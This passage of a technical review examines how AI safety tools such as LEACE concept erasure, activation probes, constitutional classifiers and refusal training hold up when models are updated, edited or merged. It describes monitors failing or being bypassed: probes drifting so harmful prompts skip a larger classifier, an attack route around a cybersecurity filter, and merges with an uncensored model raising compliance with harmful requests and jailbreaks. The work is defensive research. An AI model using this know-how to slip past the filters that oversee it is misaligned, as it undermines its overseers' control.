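LEACE guarantees that P · Cov(x, Z) is zero on the data used to fit P. An update changes this covariance, and the old P is not guaranteed to remove the new one. Changing the prompts can have the same effect, even without an update.

Suppose two round clouds of two-dimensional activations, each with variance 1, have means 2 apart along the first axis. A linear probe separates them with an AUROC of 0.921. LEACE removes the first coordinate, and the AUROC falls to 0.5. An update then rotates the difference between the means by 20 degrees, from (2, 0) to (1.88, 0.68). The old projection still removes the first coordinate, but a separation of 0.68 remains in the second. A new probe trained on the erased activations reaches an AUROC of Φ(0.68 / √2), or about 0.69.

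The next table compares this leak with the damage the same rotation would do to a frozen probe on unerased activations.

| Rotation | Frozen probe, no erasure | New probe after frozen erasure |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.921 | 0.500 |
| 10° | 0.918 | 0.597 |
| 20° | 0.908 | 0.686 |
| 35° | 0.877 | 0.791 |

At small angles, the frozen probe loses little because cos θ stays close to 1, but the frozen projection lets through a fraction sin θ of the separation, which grows almost in proportion to the angle. In this example, if an erased concept's direction rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, as Tsatsos's safety directions did, a new probe would detect the concept with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.79.

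The leak would be larger if the difference turned toward a direction in which activations vary little, because even a small gap is easy to detect there.

The old probe can't detect this leak because it uses only the first number, which the projection still holds constant. Its AUROC therefore stays at 0.5 no matter how far the concept's direction has rotated.

### Training with the projection in place

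An engineer can fine-tune a model without the projection and reattach it afterward, or leave it in place during training. Leaving it in place may not be safer, because if the concept helps with the task, training will favor any new way of encoding it.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, worked out how this happens in a two-layer linear model. The projection blocks the training signal along the removed direction, so the old encoding stays as it was. A new encoding starts to grow at once in the remaining directions, at a rate of about

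‖Pw‖ · β

where w contains the output layer's weights, P is the projection, and β is the weight that the best linear predictor would give the concept. The new encoding grows along Pw, the direction that the output layer already uses for legitimate features. A projection refitted soon afterward therefore removes some of those features too.

In a small nonlinear network, frequent refitting hid the concept from a linear probe but did not stop the network from using it. When Fel and colleagues refitted the projection at intervals of 20 steps or more, the network rebuilt a linear encoding between refits, and a linear probe could explain 90% to 93% of the variance in the concept. A fresh erasure then cut the network's accuracy to about 50%, although 65% was possible without the concept. When they refitted at intervals of 10 steps or fewer, the linear probe explained at most 1.4% of the variance.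 But a small neural network used as a probe explained 99%, and accuracy after a fresh erasure stayed at 80%, above the 65% possible without the concept. These results come from one run per setting.

The hidden encoding is roughly the product of the concept and a legitimate feature. Suppose a feature c is equally likely to be positive or negative, and the network stores c when the concept is present and −c when it is absent. The stored number averages zero in both groups, so a linear classifier can't use it to detect the concept. A nonlinear classifier can multiply it by c and recover the concept from the sign. Some of this encoding existed before the first refit, and frequent refitting increased it.

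A similar pattern appeared in DINOv2, an image model that Fel and colleagues trained to classify birds without using the background. They applied LEACE at the ninth block and left all the weights trainable. At that block, the original background direction had an AUROC of 0.44 and a new linear probe had 0.59, but a nonlinear probe had over 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes could detect the background again. Erasure at an intermediate layer can pass a linear test while the rest of the network still has the information.

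*Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (Eid, Slim and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with refitting. Its system compresses an image into 128 numbers and sends them over a noisy channel. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, the receiver should be able to determine whether the person is smiling but not whether they are male. During the last 28 epochs (passes through the training data), the system refits LEACE every five epochs, with a separate projection for each task label (smiling or not smiling). This equalizes the averages for male and non-male faces within each label, which a single overall projection wouldn't do.

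| Projection | Smile accuracy | Linear probe for sex |
|---|---|---|
| Refitted during training | 0.863 | 0.538 |
| Fitted once after training | 0.607 | 0.502 |

On FairFace, where the task was to predict gender while hiding race, accuracy was 0.756 with refitting and 0.527 with a single later fit.

The benefit was in task accuracy, not privacy. The later projection hid sex slightly better from a linear probe, as expected, because it was newly fitted to the final encoder. When Eid and colleagues turned off every privacy component on CelebA, a nonlinear attacker's accuracy was 0.553, the same as with the full system. An attacker who knew only whether the person was smiling could reach 0.580, so there was little information about sex left to hide.

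The 25-point drop in accuracy from the later projection is also surprising, because erasing a two-valued attribute removes only one of the 128 dimensions for each label. The classifier may not have adapted to the projected features. Retraining only the classifier after the final fit would show how much of the gain requires refitting during training.

### Closed-form edits to image generators

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion convert a prompt into embeddings, which are vectors that represent its words. Cross-attention layers multiply these vectors by weight matrices and use the results to guide the image. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) divides erasure methods into fine-tuning, closed-form edits to the weights, and interventions while the model generates an image. Closed-form edits permanently change the weights, whereas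 LEACE changes activations as they pass through the model.

Unified Concept Editing, or UCE, gives each unwanted embedding c a harmless replacement c*. For example, it might replace "Van Gogh" with "artist". It then looks for a new matrix W that minimizes

Σ ‖Wc − W₀c*‖² + Σ ‖Wk − W₀k‖²

where W₀ is the old matrix, the first sum covers the concepts to erase, and the second covers embeddings k of concepts to keep. The solution is

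W = (Σ W₀c*cᵀ + Σ W₀kkᵀ)(Σ ccᵀ + Σ kkᵀ)⁻¹

The edit is an ordinary least-squares solution, so it is a compromise between erasing the unwanted concepts and preserving those on the keep list. If an unwanted concept resembles one on the keep list, the edit can change both or only partly erase the unwanted one.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, replace the compromise with a strict constraint. The first projection finds the replacement c* by projecting c onto the span of a few safe concepts. The second allows only changes that have no effect on the kept embeddings. If c⊥ is the part of c outside the span of those embeddings, the change for one concept is

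ΔW = W₀(c* − c)c⊥ᵀ / ‖c⊥‖²

Multiplying ΔW by any kept embedding gives zero, while multiplying it by c gives the change needed to turn W₀c into W₀c*. The formula fails if c lies within the span of the kept embeddings, because c⊥ is then zero.

Zhang and colleagues erased ten kinds of object, such as churches and golf balls, one at a time from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used an image classifier to measure how often the model still drew the erased object and how much worse it drew the other nine. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) is a method that fine-tunes the model.

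| Method | Erased object still recognized | Accuracy lost on other objects (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 85.9% | – |
| ESD (trained) | 7.2% | 19.5 |
| UCE (closed-form) | 7.8% | 6.7 |
| Double projections (closed-form) | 0.8% | 2.4 |

The other objects still degrade slightly because the constraint doesn't cover the word-position information that the model adds to the embeddings. Both closed-form edits take seconds, while the trained methods take minutes or hours. These tests measure the model immediately after the edit, so they don't show whether the erasure would last through further training.

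### Whether erased concepts return

In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) tested seven erasure methods against ordinary fine-tuning. They erased concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned it on related images that didn't include those concepts. For instance, after erasing 100 celebrities, they fine-tuned the model on pictures of other celebrities. The table shows how often classifiers still recognized the erased content before and after fine-tuning.

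| Method | Type | Celebrities | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Trained | 14.4% → 95.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% | 54.7% → 84.0% |
| SDD | Trained | 55.6% → 96.5% | 0.0% → 35.5% | – |
| EraseDiff | Trained | 0.0% → 69.3% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 31.7% → 87.6% |
| SHS | Trained | 7.5% → 89.3% | 39.9% → 99.9% | 40.3% → 84.8% |
| SalUn | Trained | 36.3% → 93.9% | 83.1% → 91.3% | 84.0% → 87.2% |
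| MACE | Both | 4.2% → 39.1% | 4.5% → 3.3% | 27.5% → 31.9% |
| UCE | Closed-form | 0.1% → 0.4% | 2.3% → 3.0% | 64.9% → 67.0% |

Fine-tuning almost completely reversed several trained erasures but barely affected UCE's. However, UCE had removed little unsafe content in the first place, so its stability there is not an achievement. UCE works best when a concept is tied to particular words, such as a celebrity's name, but a picture can show violence or harassment without any such word in the prompt.

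Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that UCE holds up under fine-tuning because it maps the unwanted concept directly to a more general one and changes only the cross-attention weights. LoRA fine-tuning after UCE did not bring back the erased concepts, and fine-tuning all the weights brought them back only slightly. But UCE is the only purely closed-form method of the seven, so other closed-form edits may not be as durable. On at least one object task, prompts for a permitted object sometimes produced an erased one after fine-tuning, and this happened with UCE as well as ESD, SDD and MACE. With MACE, for example, a prompt for an airplane produced a car.

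A less thorough erasure can survive fine-tuning better than a more thorough one. *Beyond Prompt Attacks* (2026) scores how thoroughly a concept has disappeared from the predictions that the generator uses to turn noise into an image, with higher scores meaning more thorough removal. ESD had a median score of 210 and UCE 107, and ESD scored higher for every concept compared. RECE, a closed-form method like UCE, scored about as well as erasure by fine-tuning. However, ordinary fine-tuning brought concepts back more easily after ESD than after UCE.

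Training on the erased concept itself is a harder test. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, found that it reversed both UCE and ESD, and *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reports a similar result for an artistic style. Closed-form erasure may therefore withstand a developer's routine updates but not a deliberate attempt to restore the concept.

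Repeating a closed-form edit on weights that already contain earlier edits can ruin the model. In *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) erased 100 celebrities one after another. With UCE, a classifier's recognition rate for the celebrities meant to be kept fell from 70.6% to zero. Each edit protects only the concepts on its keep list, and the small errors elsewhere add up, especially when successive edits push the outputs in similar directions. Their own method, which protects the shared replacement and steers new edits away from the directions of earlier ones, kept recognition at 65.9%.

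Suriyakumar and colleagues erased 100 celebrities together and limited their study to models that remained useful. This suggests that it would be safer in routine updates to fine-tune an unedited copy of the model first, then compute the erasure for all the unwanted concepts at once.

### Rechecking an erasure

To recheck a projection on activations, the operator runs labeled prompts through the updated model with the old projection active, then computes the covariance between the erased activations and the label. It should be close to zero. It won't be exactly zero on new prompts, even without an update, so the operator should also compute it with the labels shuffled several times. If the real covariance is no larger than the shuffled ones, there is no detectable leak in the average activations for each label.

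The size of the covariance doesn't show how easily a classifier could use it, so the next step is to train a new linear probe on the erased activations. Fitting the projection, training the probe and computing the final score require three separate sets of prompts. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) describes such a split, with 120 examples for fitting the eraser, 40 for training the probe and 40 for testing. A test that small can miss a leak, because with 20 examples per group, the AUROC of a useless probe has a standard error of 0.09. The 0.69 from the 20-degree rotation would then be about two standard errors above chance. With 500 examples per group, the standard error is 0.02.

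If the probe beats chance, the operator can recompute LEACE from the updated model's unerased activations and repeat the test. The formula inverts a covariance matrix, and the inverse is unreliable with fewer examples than dimensions. Belrose and colleagues used about four million tokens in their largest experiments. Eid and colleagues stabilized their covariance estimate with shrinkage, which pulls it slightly toward a simpler matrix. The operator should also compare the model's ordinary performance under the old and new projections, because the concept may now share a direction with something useful.

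Even when a linear probe performs at chance, the activations may still encode the concept nonlinearly. To check, the operator can train a small neural network on the same erased activations and fit linear probes at later layers, where the concept may have become linearly readable again. If the linear probe fails at the erased layer but the neural network succeeds, recomputing LEACE won't help, because the group averages are already equal. Nonlinear erasers exist, but Belrose and colleagues note that those fitted against one type of nonlinear classifier don't work well against others. They suspect that no practical edit can stop every nonlinear classifier without destroying useful information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

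If the purpose is to keep a decision from depending on the concept, the operator can test the decision directly. For a model that screens job applications, the operator can change only the applicant's sex in each application and compare the scores. A difference shows that the model still uses the information, whether or not it is encoded linearly.

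## Input and output filters when the model behind them changes

Some filters run on their own model, so updating the monitored model doesn't change their weights or the scores they give the same text. However, running a separate model costs money on every query. A filter that reuses the monitored model's activations costs almost nothing to run, but like any other probe, it can become less accurate when that model is updated.

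### What each design depends on

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that Anthropic builds by training a separate language model on examples of permitted and forbidden text. Other models generate these examples from a written set of rules called a constitution. Updating the main model doesn't change the score this kind of input filter gives a prompt. It can change how often an output filter flags answers, because the updated model may write longer or more technical ones.

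An input filter reads only prompts, so running stored prompts through it again reveals nothing about the model update. To test an output filter, the operator has to have the new model answer the prompts and then score its answers. Neither test shows whether the rules still suit the model. For example, a rule that allows detailed virology questions may be safe when the model can only repeat a textbook but become unsafe once it can troubleshoot an experiment.

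An activation filter is usually a probe, but it can also be a piece of the model itself. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues retrained a copy of an Anthropic model's last layer as a classifier that shares all the earlier layers with the original. After a model update, this copy would receive activations from layers it wasn't trained with, just as a frozen probe does. The operator could keep the old model running to supply the activations the copy was trained on, but would then have to run two full models.

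A two-stage system runs a low-compute probe on every prompt and sends the uncertain cases to a larger classifier. Updating the model behind the filter can shift the probe's scores and so change which prompts reach the classifier. The classifier may change too. In the cascade Kramár and colleagues built, it is a Gemini model with fixed instructions, and replacing that model could change the classifications.

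### Running costs

According to Cunningham and colleagues, using Claude 3.5 Haiku as a filter for Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of running the model. To find cheaper options, they trained several classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought help with biological weapons. They compared detection rates at false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10% on tests that included unfamiliar jailbreaks.

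| Filter | Added computation | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifier | 25% | Baseline |
| Last layer retrained | 4.25%* | About the same as the 25% classifier |
| Probe after an added question | 3% | Between separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Moving-average probe | 0.1%* | Between separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Mean probe | 0.1%* | Worse than a separate classifier costing 0.6% |

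The figures with asterisks are illustrative, because the real ones depend on confidential details of the model.

The two cheapest probes differ only in how they combine the scores of individual tokens. The mean probe averages over the whole prompt. The moving-average probe updates a running value at each token,

new value = 0.5 × token score + 0.5 × old value

and reports the highest value it reaches. If four consecutive tokens in a 1,000-token prompt score 0.9 and the rest score 0.1, the mean is only 0.103, but the moving average climbs to 0.85.

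The same sensitivity can produce false alarms. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, a mean probe missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts, while a moving-average probe missed 2%. But the moving-average probe flagged 14% of long harmless prompts, compared with 0.5% for the mean probe. The probe they selected passes the activations through a small neural network and takes weighted averages over ten-token windows. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts.

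Probes need so much less compute than language models that the exact ratio hardly matters. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) estimates that a linear probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. The model needs roughly two operations per parameter, or 54 billion per token, about 140,000 times as many. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) report a millionfold reduction in compute compared with medium-sized language-model monitors that perform about as well. Kramár and colleagues report a reduction of more than 10,000-fold. These ratios refer to different monitors, so they don't show that one probe needs less compute than another.

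For a two-stage system, Cunningham and colleagues calculate the cost as

total cost = cost of probe + f × cost of larger classifier

where f is the share of harmless prompts that the probe passes on. They ignore harmful prompts because these make up so little of real traffic. With their largest model as the second stage, the probe cut the cost more than tenfold without much loss of performance. In the Gemini tests, a cascade made fewer weighted errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, and the error was lowest when the probe deferred about 8% of queries, although the uncertainty ranges were wide.

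These comparisons may make the two-stage design look better than it is. The attackers in Cunningham and colleagues' test data were targeting other classifiers, and an attacker who learns to fool the probe never reaches the larger classifier.

### A shifted probe in a two-stage system

The probe in the earlier example of alarm thresholds has scores that average 0 on harmless prompts and 3 on harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 1. The operator now sends every prompt that scores above 1.41 to a larger classifier, including 8% of harmless ones. If the probe uses 0.1% as much compute as the monitored model and the classifier uses 25%, the average total for harmless prompts is 0.1 + 0.08 × 25, or 2.1%. The table applies the two score changes from that example.

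| | Harmless prompts passed on | Total cost | Harmful prompts the classifier never sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 8.0% | 2.1% | 5.5% |
| Scores × 1.1, plus 0.5 | 20.5% | 5.2% | 1.5% |
| Scores minus 0.5 | 2.8% | 0.8% | 13.7% |

An upward shift is noticeable because it raises the bill, while a downward shift lowers the bill but more than doubles the share of harmful prompts that bypass the larger classifier. Operators don't need labels to monitor the share of traffic passed to that classifier, and a sudden fall after an update is as important to investigate as a rise. The share can also change because users are sending different prompts, so stored benign prompts give a cleaner comparison.

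A two-stage system usually has a looser threshold than a probe that blocks prompts by itself. This might make it less sensitive to updates, but the evidence is mixed. Shire and Kim found 11 cases in which a 1% threshold had failed, and five of these were within the limits at 5%. But another of their tests detected damage in more pairs of models at 5% than at 1%.

Resetting the threshold requires running 1,000 stored benign prompts through the updated model once, and it doesn't change the probe. This restores the false-positive rate but not necessarily the true-positive rate.

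Kramár and colleagues train their probes on the deployed Gemini model's activations and study changes in the inputs: longer prompts, conversations with several turns, and jailbreaks. They don't test what happens to the probes when Gemini itself changes, so their success with long prompts is no evidence that a probe will still work on a new checkpoint.

Some of their engineering choices still affect how hard a model update would be to handle. They can reset the cascade's two thresholds without retraining the probe. They save activations to disk to test new probe designs quickly, but they would have to collect these again for a new model because its activations would differ. Collecting them again is manageable because the training set has only 3,175 prompts, all short. Training on long prompts as well cost 22 times as much in their experiments, so a probe that generalizes from short prompts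 to long ones saves money at every refit.

### Keeping scores comparable across releases

Many systems use one detector score for several decisions. A company might block a request at a 0.1% false-positive rate, alert staff at 1% and log it at 10%. If each new version of the detector changes the scores, every team that uses them has to find new thresholds.

*Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) avoids this by giving the published score a fixed meaning. At each release, the method sorts the new detector's scores on benign examples and estimates the share of benign inputs that score above each value. It then converts the raw scores to a scale on which 0.30 always means a 1% false-positive rate and 0.50 means 0.1%. Other teams can therefore keep the same thresholds even though the raw thresholds change with each release.

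Berlin, who works at Cisco, tested the method on a credit-card fraud detector, using 59,706 legitimate transactions to fit the scale and another 139,315 to check it.

| Published score | Raw score | Intended false-positive rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0008 | 10% | 10.053% |
| 0.30 | 0.0036 | 1% | 1.023% |
| 0.50 | 0.0207 | 0.1% | 0.1005% |
| 0.70 | 0.9993 | 0.01% | 0.0093% |

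The last row is based on only 13 false alarms, and its 95% interval runs from 0.005% to 0.016%. The test also used one version of one detector, so it shows that the scale can be accurate but not how accurate it stays across releases. Berlin is concerned with new releases of the detector, not of a language model that it guards. The same calculation should work for a probe on an updated model, because it needs only benign scores from the new version.

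A strict threshold needs far more benign examples than a loose one. To estimate a false-positive rate p to within a fraction r of its value, with about 95% confidence, an operator needs roughly

n = 4 / (r²p)

examples. For a rate of 0.1% and a margin of 25%, n is 64,000. With Shire and Kim's 1,000 stored prompts and a 1% target, the margin is 63%, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.6%. At the 0.1% refusal rate that *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses, 1,000 prompts would contain about one false alarm, too few to set a threshold.

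Berlin also assumes that benign traffic changes slowly. A new language model may break this assumption, because people bring it tasks that the old one couldn't do. The operator can use prompts stored before the release to detect a shift in the probe's scores, but needs recent traffic to estimate the false-positive rate that users experience. Calibration also can't repair a weak detector. If a new version catches fewer attacks at a 0.1% false-positive rate, its published scores will still look normal.

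### Classifiers under simulated drift

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, report a much more alarming result. They trained toxicity classifiers on the final-token activations of two small Qwen models, with each activation scaled to length 1, then added random noise to the test activations while leaving the classifiers unchanged. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.03 per coordinate reduced AUROC from at least 0.85 to about 0.50. The classifiers' average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and they made 72% of their errors with confidence above 0.8.

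Noise of 0.02 in each coordinate turns the activation by about 31 degrees, not the roughly one degree that the paper describes. Across all 896 coordinates, the noise has a total length of about 0.02 × √896, or 0.6, compared with 1 for the activation itself. The one-degree figure therefore makes these classifiers seem far more fragile than they are.

Tsatsos's safety directions rotated by a similar angle with almost no loss of AUROC. The results likely differ partly because Sahoo and colleagues disturb each input independently, which scrambles the order of the scores, whereas a real update changes related inputs in related ways. Their paper acknowledges that real updates may behave differently.

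They also added one fixed vector to every activation, and AUROC again fell to near chance. This result is harder to explain, because a shared shift doesn't reorder a linear classifier's scores, and rescaling the activations afterward should matter little at the sizes they used. It casts doubt on the whole simulation, and the simulation's figures are a poor guide to how often real updates break a filter.

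The warning about confidence is better supported. A logistic classifier's confidence is high whenever a prompt's score is far from the decision boundary, on either side. If a model update moves a harmful prompt far onto the harmless side, the classifier will mislabel it with high confidence. Operators therefore can't use average confidence in place of labeled tests.

Sahoo and colleagues also conclude that instruction tuning makes toxic text harder to separate, but they compare a base model with 0.6 billion parameters to a tuned model with 4 billion. Tsatsos compared base models with their own tuned versions and found that harmful and harmless prompts were easier to separate after tuning.

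### How Anthropic retuned Fable 5's filters

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and retrained the model's filters, which are smaller AI systems, at least twice in the next two months.

Fable 5 can outperform experts on some complex biology tasks, so Anthropic launched it with a filter that sent almost all biology queries to a less capable model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how staff then spent several weeks revising the filter. They rewrote its constitution to specify the exemptions for benign uses in more detail, consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained it. In the company's tests, the number of biology queries sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%. The announcement doesn't report the rate of missed harmful requests, so it isn't clear whether the new filter misses more of them than the old one.

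In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on cybersecurity safeguards. It set the filter to block more requests that were probably benign than at any previous launch, but Amazon researchers still found a way around it. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), by June 30 the company had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

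Anthropic attributes these changes to the model's new abilities and to a new attack, not to shifted activations, so a filter with its own model would have needed the same work. *Constitutional Classifiers* had already reported, from preliminary experiments, that adding harmless topics to the constitution and retraining could reduce false positives.

### Cost per query and upkeep per update

An activation filter saves money on each query but needs extra work after each update. It is the cheaper choice when

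queries between updates × saving per query > extra upkeep per update

Suppose a query costs one cent to answer. If a text filter adds 25% to that cost and a probe adds 0.1%, the probe saves about $2,490 per million queries. If refitting and checking the probe costs $10,000 per model update, the savings cover that cost after about four million queries. That takes four days for a service with a million queries a day, but more than a year for one with 10,000 a day. If the model changed every five hours, as Cursor's does, the busier service would handle only about 208,000 queries between updates. The probe would save about $520 in that time, so the operator would have to automate nearly all the refitting and checking to save money overall.

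The number of checks also depends on the number of probes. Cyber Security News reports that Anthropic introduced six new cybersecurity probes with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and Fortune (2026) describes them as monitoring the model's internal activity while it responds. Carrying all six over to each of the four Opus models that followed by September would have required 24 checks.

The text filter's maintenance advantage over a probe is greatest when an update changes the model's activations but leaves its abilities and writing much the same. When the rules change, as they did for Fable 5's biology filter, both need new examples and retraining, and the probe takes less compute to retrain because it is far smaller than a language model.

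A large service can use a two-stage system to keep most of the savings without relying on an outdated probe. After an update, the operator can send every prompt to the larger classifier until the probe passes its checks. In the earlier example, this raises the cost of filtering from 2.1% to about 25% of the cost of the monitored model. If the checks take one day and updates arrive every 25 days, filtering averages about 3% of the model's cost. The operator needs enough spare capacity to run the larger classifier on all traffic for that day, and also has to test the classifier on the new model's traffic.

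## Safety tools under model merging

Merging combines several fine-tuned models into one without further training. For example, merging a model that is good at math with one that is good at medicine can produce a single model with some of both skills. A safety tool fitted on one of these parent models then has to work on a model made partly from the others.

### Adding weight differences

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) introduced the basic recipe. Subtracting the base model's weights from a fine-tune's weights gives a weight difference, also called a task vector. The merge adds several of these to the base:

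θ_merge = θ_base + Σ λᵢ(θᵢ − θ_base)

where θ stands for all of a model's weights and λᵢ sets how much of fine-tune i to include. Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the base, 0.60 in the math model and 0.46 in the medical model. With both λs at 0.5, the merged weight is 0.50 + 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.53, the average of the two fine-tunes. With both at 1, it is 0.56.

Other methods change how the models combine. TIES drops small changes. When fine-tunes move a weight in opposite directions, it keeps only the changes in the stronger direction, which here is the math model's. DARE drops changes at random and enlarges the rest. SLERP interpolates between two models along an arc instead of a straight line.

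The parents need a common base because the order of the units inside a network is arbitrary. Averaging two separately trained models mixes units that do different jobs, whereas fine-tunes of one base keep the original order. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, also give a bound for the average of two models:

loss of the average ≤ average loss + (L/8) × ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

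where L limits how sharply the loss can curve. Doubling the distance between the parents quadruples the loss that merging could add. The bound covers only the loss, so it doesn't limit how far a safety direction can move.

Merging can also mean folding a single LoRA adapter into its base model. Duan's benchmark tested adapters both folded in and loaded at run time. Of the cells that had a big drop in AUROC in at least one of these setups, 98% had one in both. We can't extend this result to merges of several fine-tunes, which combine changes that no one has run together before.

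### A frozen probe on a blend of two models

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, found a regularity that would make merges fairly predictable. When they averaged the weights of two fine-tunes, the activations at each layer were often close to the average of the parents' activations:

activation in merge ≈ α × activation in parent 1 + (1 − α) × activation in parent 2

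If this held exactly, a linear probe's score on the merged model, before the logistic function, would be the same weighted average of its scores on the parent models.

Suppose an operator fits a probe on parent A and sets the threshold at 2.33, for a false-positive rate of 1%. On parent B, scores are 1 higher on average. Scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in both models, and the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.8 within each group of prompts.

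| Model | Average benign score | Average harmful score | Standard deviation | False-positive rate | True-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent A | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1.0% | 75% | 0.983 |
| Parent B | 1 | 4 | 1 | 9.2% | 95% | 0.983 |
| Equal blend | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.95 | 2.7% | 89% | 0.987 |

The AUROC rises slightly because averaging cancels some of the noise in the scores, but the false-positive rate is 2.7 times the target. Averaging the two parents' correct thresholds, 2.33 and 3.33, gives 2.83, which is too high because the merged model's scores are less spread out than either parent's. At that threshold, the false-positive rate is 0.7%. The correct threshold is 2.71, which an operator can find only by scoring benign prompts on the merged model or by knowing how the parents' scores vary together.

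A merged model's scores can also fall outside the range of its parents' scores. Suppose two fine-tunes each raise the base model's scores by 1. If the developer adds both weight differences to the base model in full, and scores change linearly with the weights, the merged model's scores would rise by 2.

It isn't clear how well this linearity holds in current chat models. Zhou and colleagues tested small image classifiers, vision transformers and T5, an older language model, and note that it may not hold for every network. *Watch Where You Linearize* (2026) reports that a linear forecast of how merged models interfere with each other was accurate for nearby candidates but not for a complete merge.

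Activations also drift unevenly across tokens and layers. Sharma, Padala and Subramanian (2026), in *DARTS*, merged chat, math and code versions of Llama-2-7B and compared the final-layer activations with each parent's. The gap was often two to three times as large at tokens 100 to 256 as in the first 50, because errors accumulate from token to token. *Revitalizing the Beginning* (2026) found the largest drift in deeper layers. A probe that reads the last token of a long prompt at a late layer may therefore be especially exposed to drift. Some drift is unavoidable because a blend of two different activations can't equal both, though a probe might not read the directions that moved.

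### Refusals and toxicity after merging

Hammoud and colleagues showed in 2024 that one misaligned parent can compromise the safety of a merge. Ma, Shi and colleagues tested this on 120 merges in *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026). They merged each of three chat models separately with a math fine-tune and an "uncensored" model whose refusal direction had been removed, using four merging methods and five values of λ. They counted how many of 400 harmful requests each merge complied with, including only responses that two automated judges both classified as compliant.

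Qwen2.5-7B complied with 20% of the requests before merging and Llama-3.1-8B with 17%. Adding the uncensored model raised these rates to as much as 61% and 54%. Adding the math model lowered them at every λ, to as little as 9% and 7%, but most of this apparent improvement came from how the judges scored requests for copyrighted text. Mistral-7B complied with 48% before merging and with 51% to 65% after either addition. So merging in a harmless model can also weaken refusals if the original model's were already weak. The choice of merging method changed compliance rates by at most 3.5 points.

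A merged model that refuses most plain harmful requests can still be vulnerable to jailbreaks. Gemma-2-9B with the math addition complied with only 2% of plain harmful requests, but with 60% when Ma and colleagues used public jailbreak templates. The unmerged Gemma complied with 64% under the same templates, so the merge had inherited the vulnerability.

Merging can also weaken safety training when none of the parent models is harmful. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) blended instruct models with their own base models to reduce overconfidence. They measured safety with ToxiGen, a toxicity test on which higher scores are better. The table also includes Gemma's score on an instruction-following test.

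| Share of instruct model (λ) | Gemma-3-12B, ToxiGen | Gemma-3-12B, instructions | Qwen2.5-7B, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 43.2 | 19.4 | 60.3 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 47.5 | 58.5 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 55.5 | 58.3 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 76.2 | 58.1 |
| 1 (instruct) | 86.4 | 77.1 | 82.8 |

At λ = 0.9, Gemma followed instructions almost as well as the pure instruct model but had lost 28 points on ToxiGen. A developer who tested only ordinary performance would probably have approved the merged model. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge stayed within about four points in both model families.

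Gemma's score barely changed between 0.8 and 0.9, which makes the size of the jump between 0.9 and 1 more suspicious. There are no measurements in between, and a difference in how the models handled the test's format could produce a similar jump. Hu and colleagues also argue that no merge is less safe than the public base model, but all nine Qwen merges scored 1.0 to 2.5 points below the base on ToxiGen, although gaps that small may be noise. In any case, an operator would want to compare the merge with the instruct model it replaces.

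Two safety skills can also interfere with each other when models are merged. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Gemma-3-1B to grade medical prompts on four levels of harm and another to refuse jailbreaks, then merged the two. The merged models still refused 81% to 85% of jailbreaks, compared with 88% for the refusal model, but grading accuracy fell from 77% to at most 12.9%.

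The two weight differences were almost perpendicular, so they didn't cancel each other out, but the refusal model's was four to five times as large as the other in every layer. The refusal model had been trained on far more data. When Choudhary and colleagues matched the amounts of data, grading accuracy still reached only 20% with the best merging method, and that merged model refused only 29% of jailbreaks.

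Random guessing among four levels would be right about 25% of the time, so the merged models had probably stopped giving valid grades rather than misjudging the harm. Their activations may still have contained the harm level. A probe fitted on the grading model could have tested this, but the study measured the models' answers and which attention heads those answers depended on.

### Restoring safety by weight arithmetic

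If adding weight differences can weaken refusals, adding a different one may strengthen them again. The basic form is

θ_restored = θ_fine-tuned + λ(θ_aligned − θ_unaligned)

where the two models in brackets share a base and differ mainly in safety training. If a weight is 0.50 in the aligned model, 0.44 in the unaligned one and 0.47 in the fine-tune, then λ = 0.5 gives 0.50.

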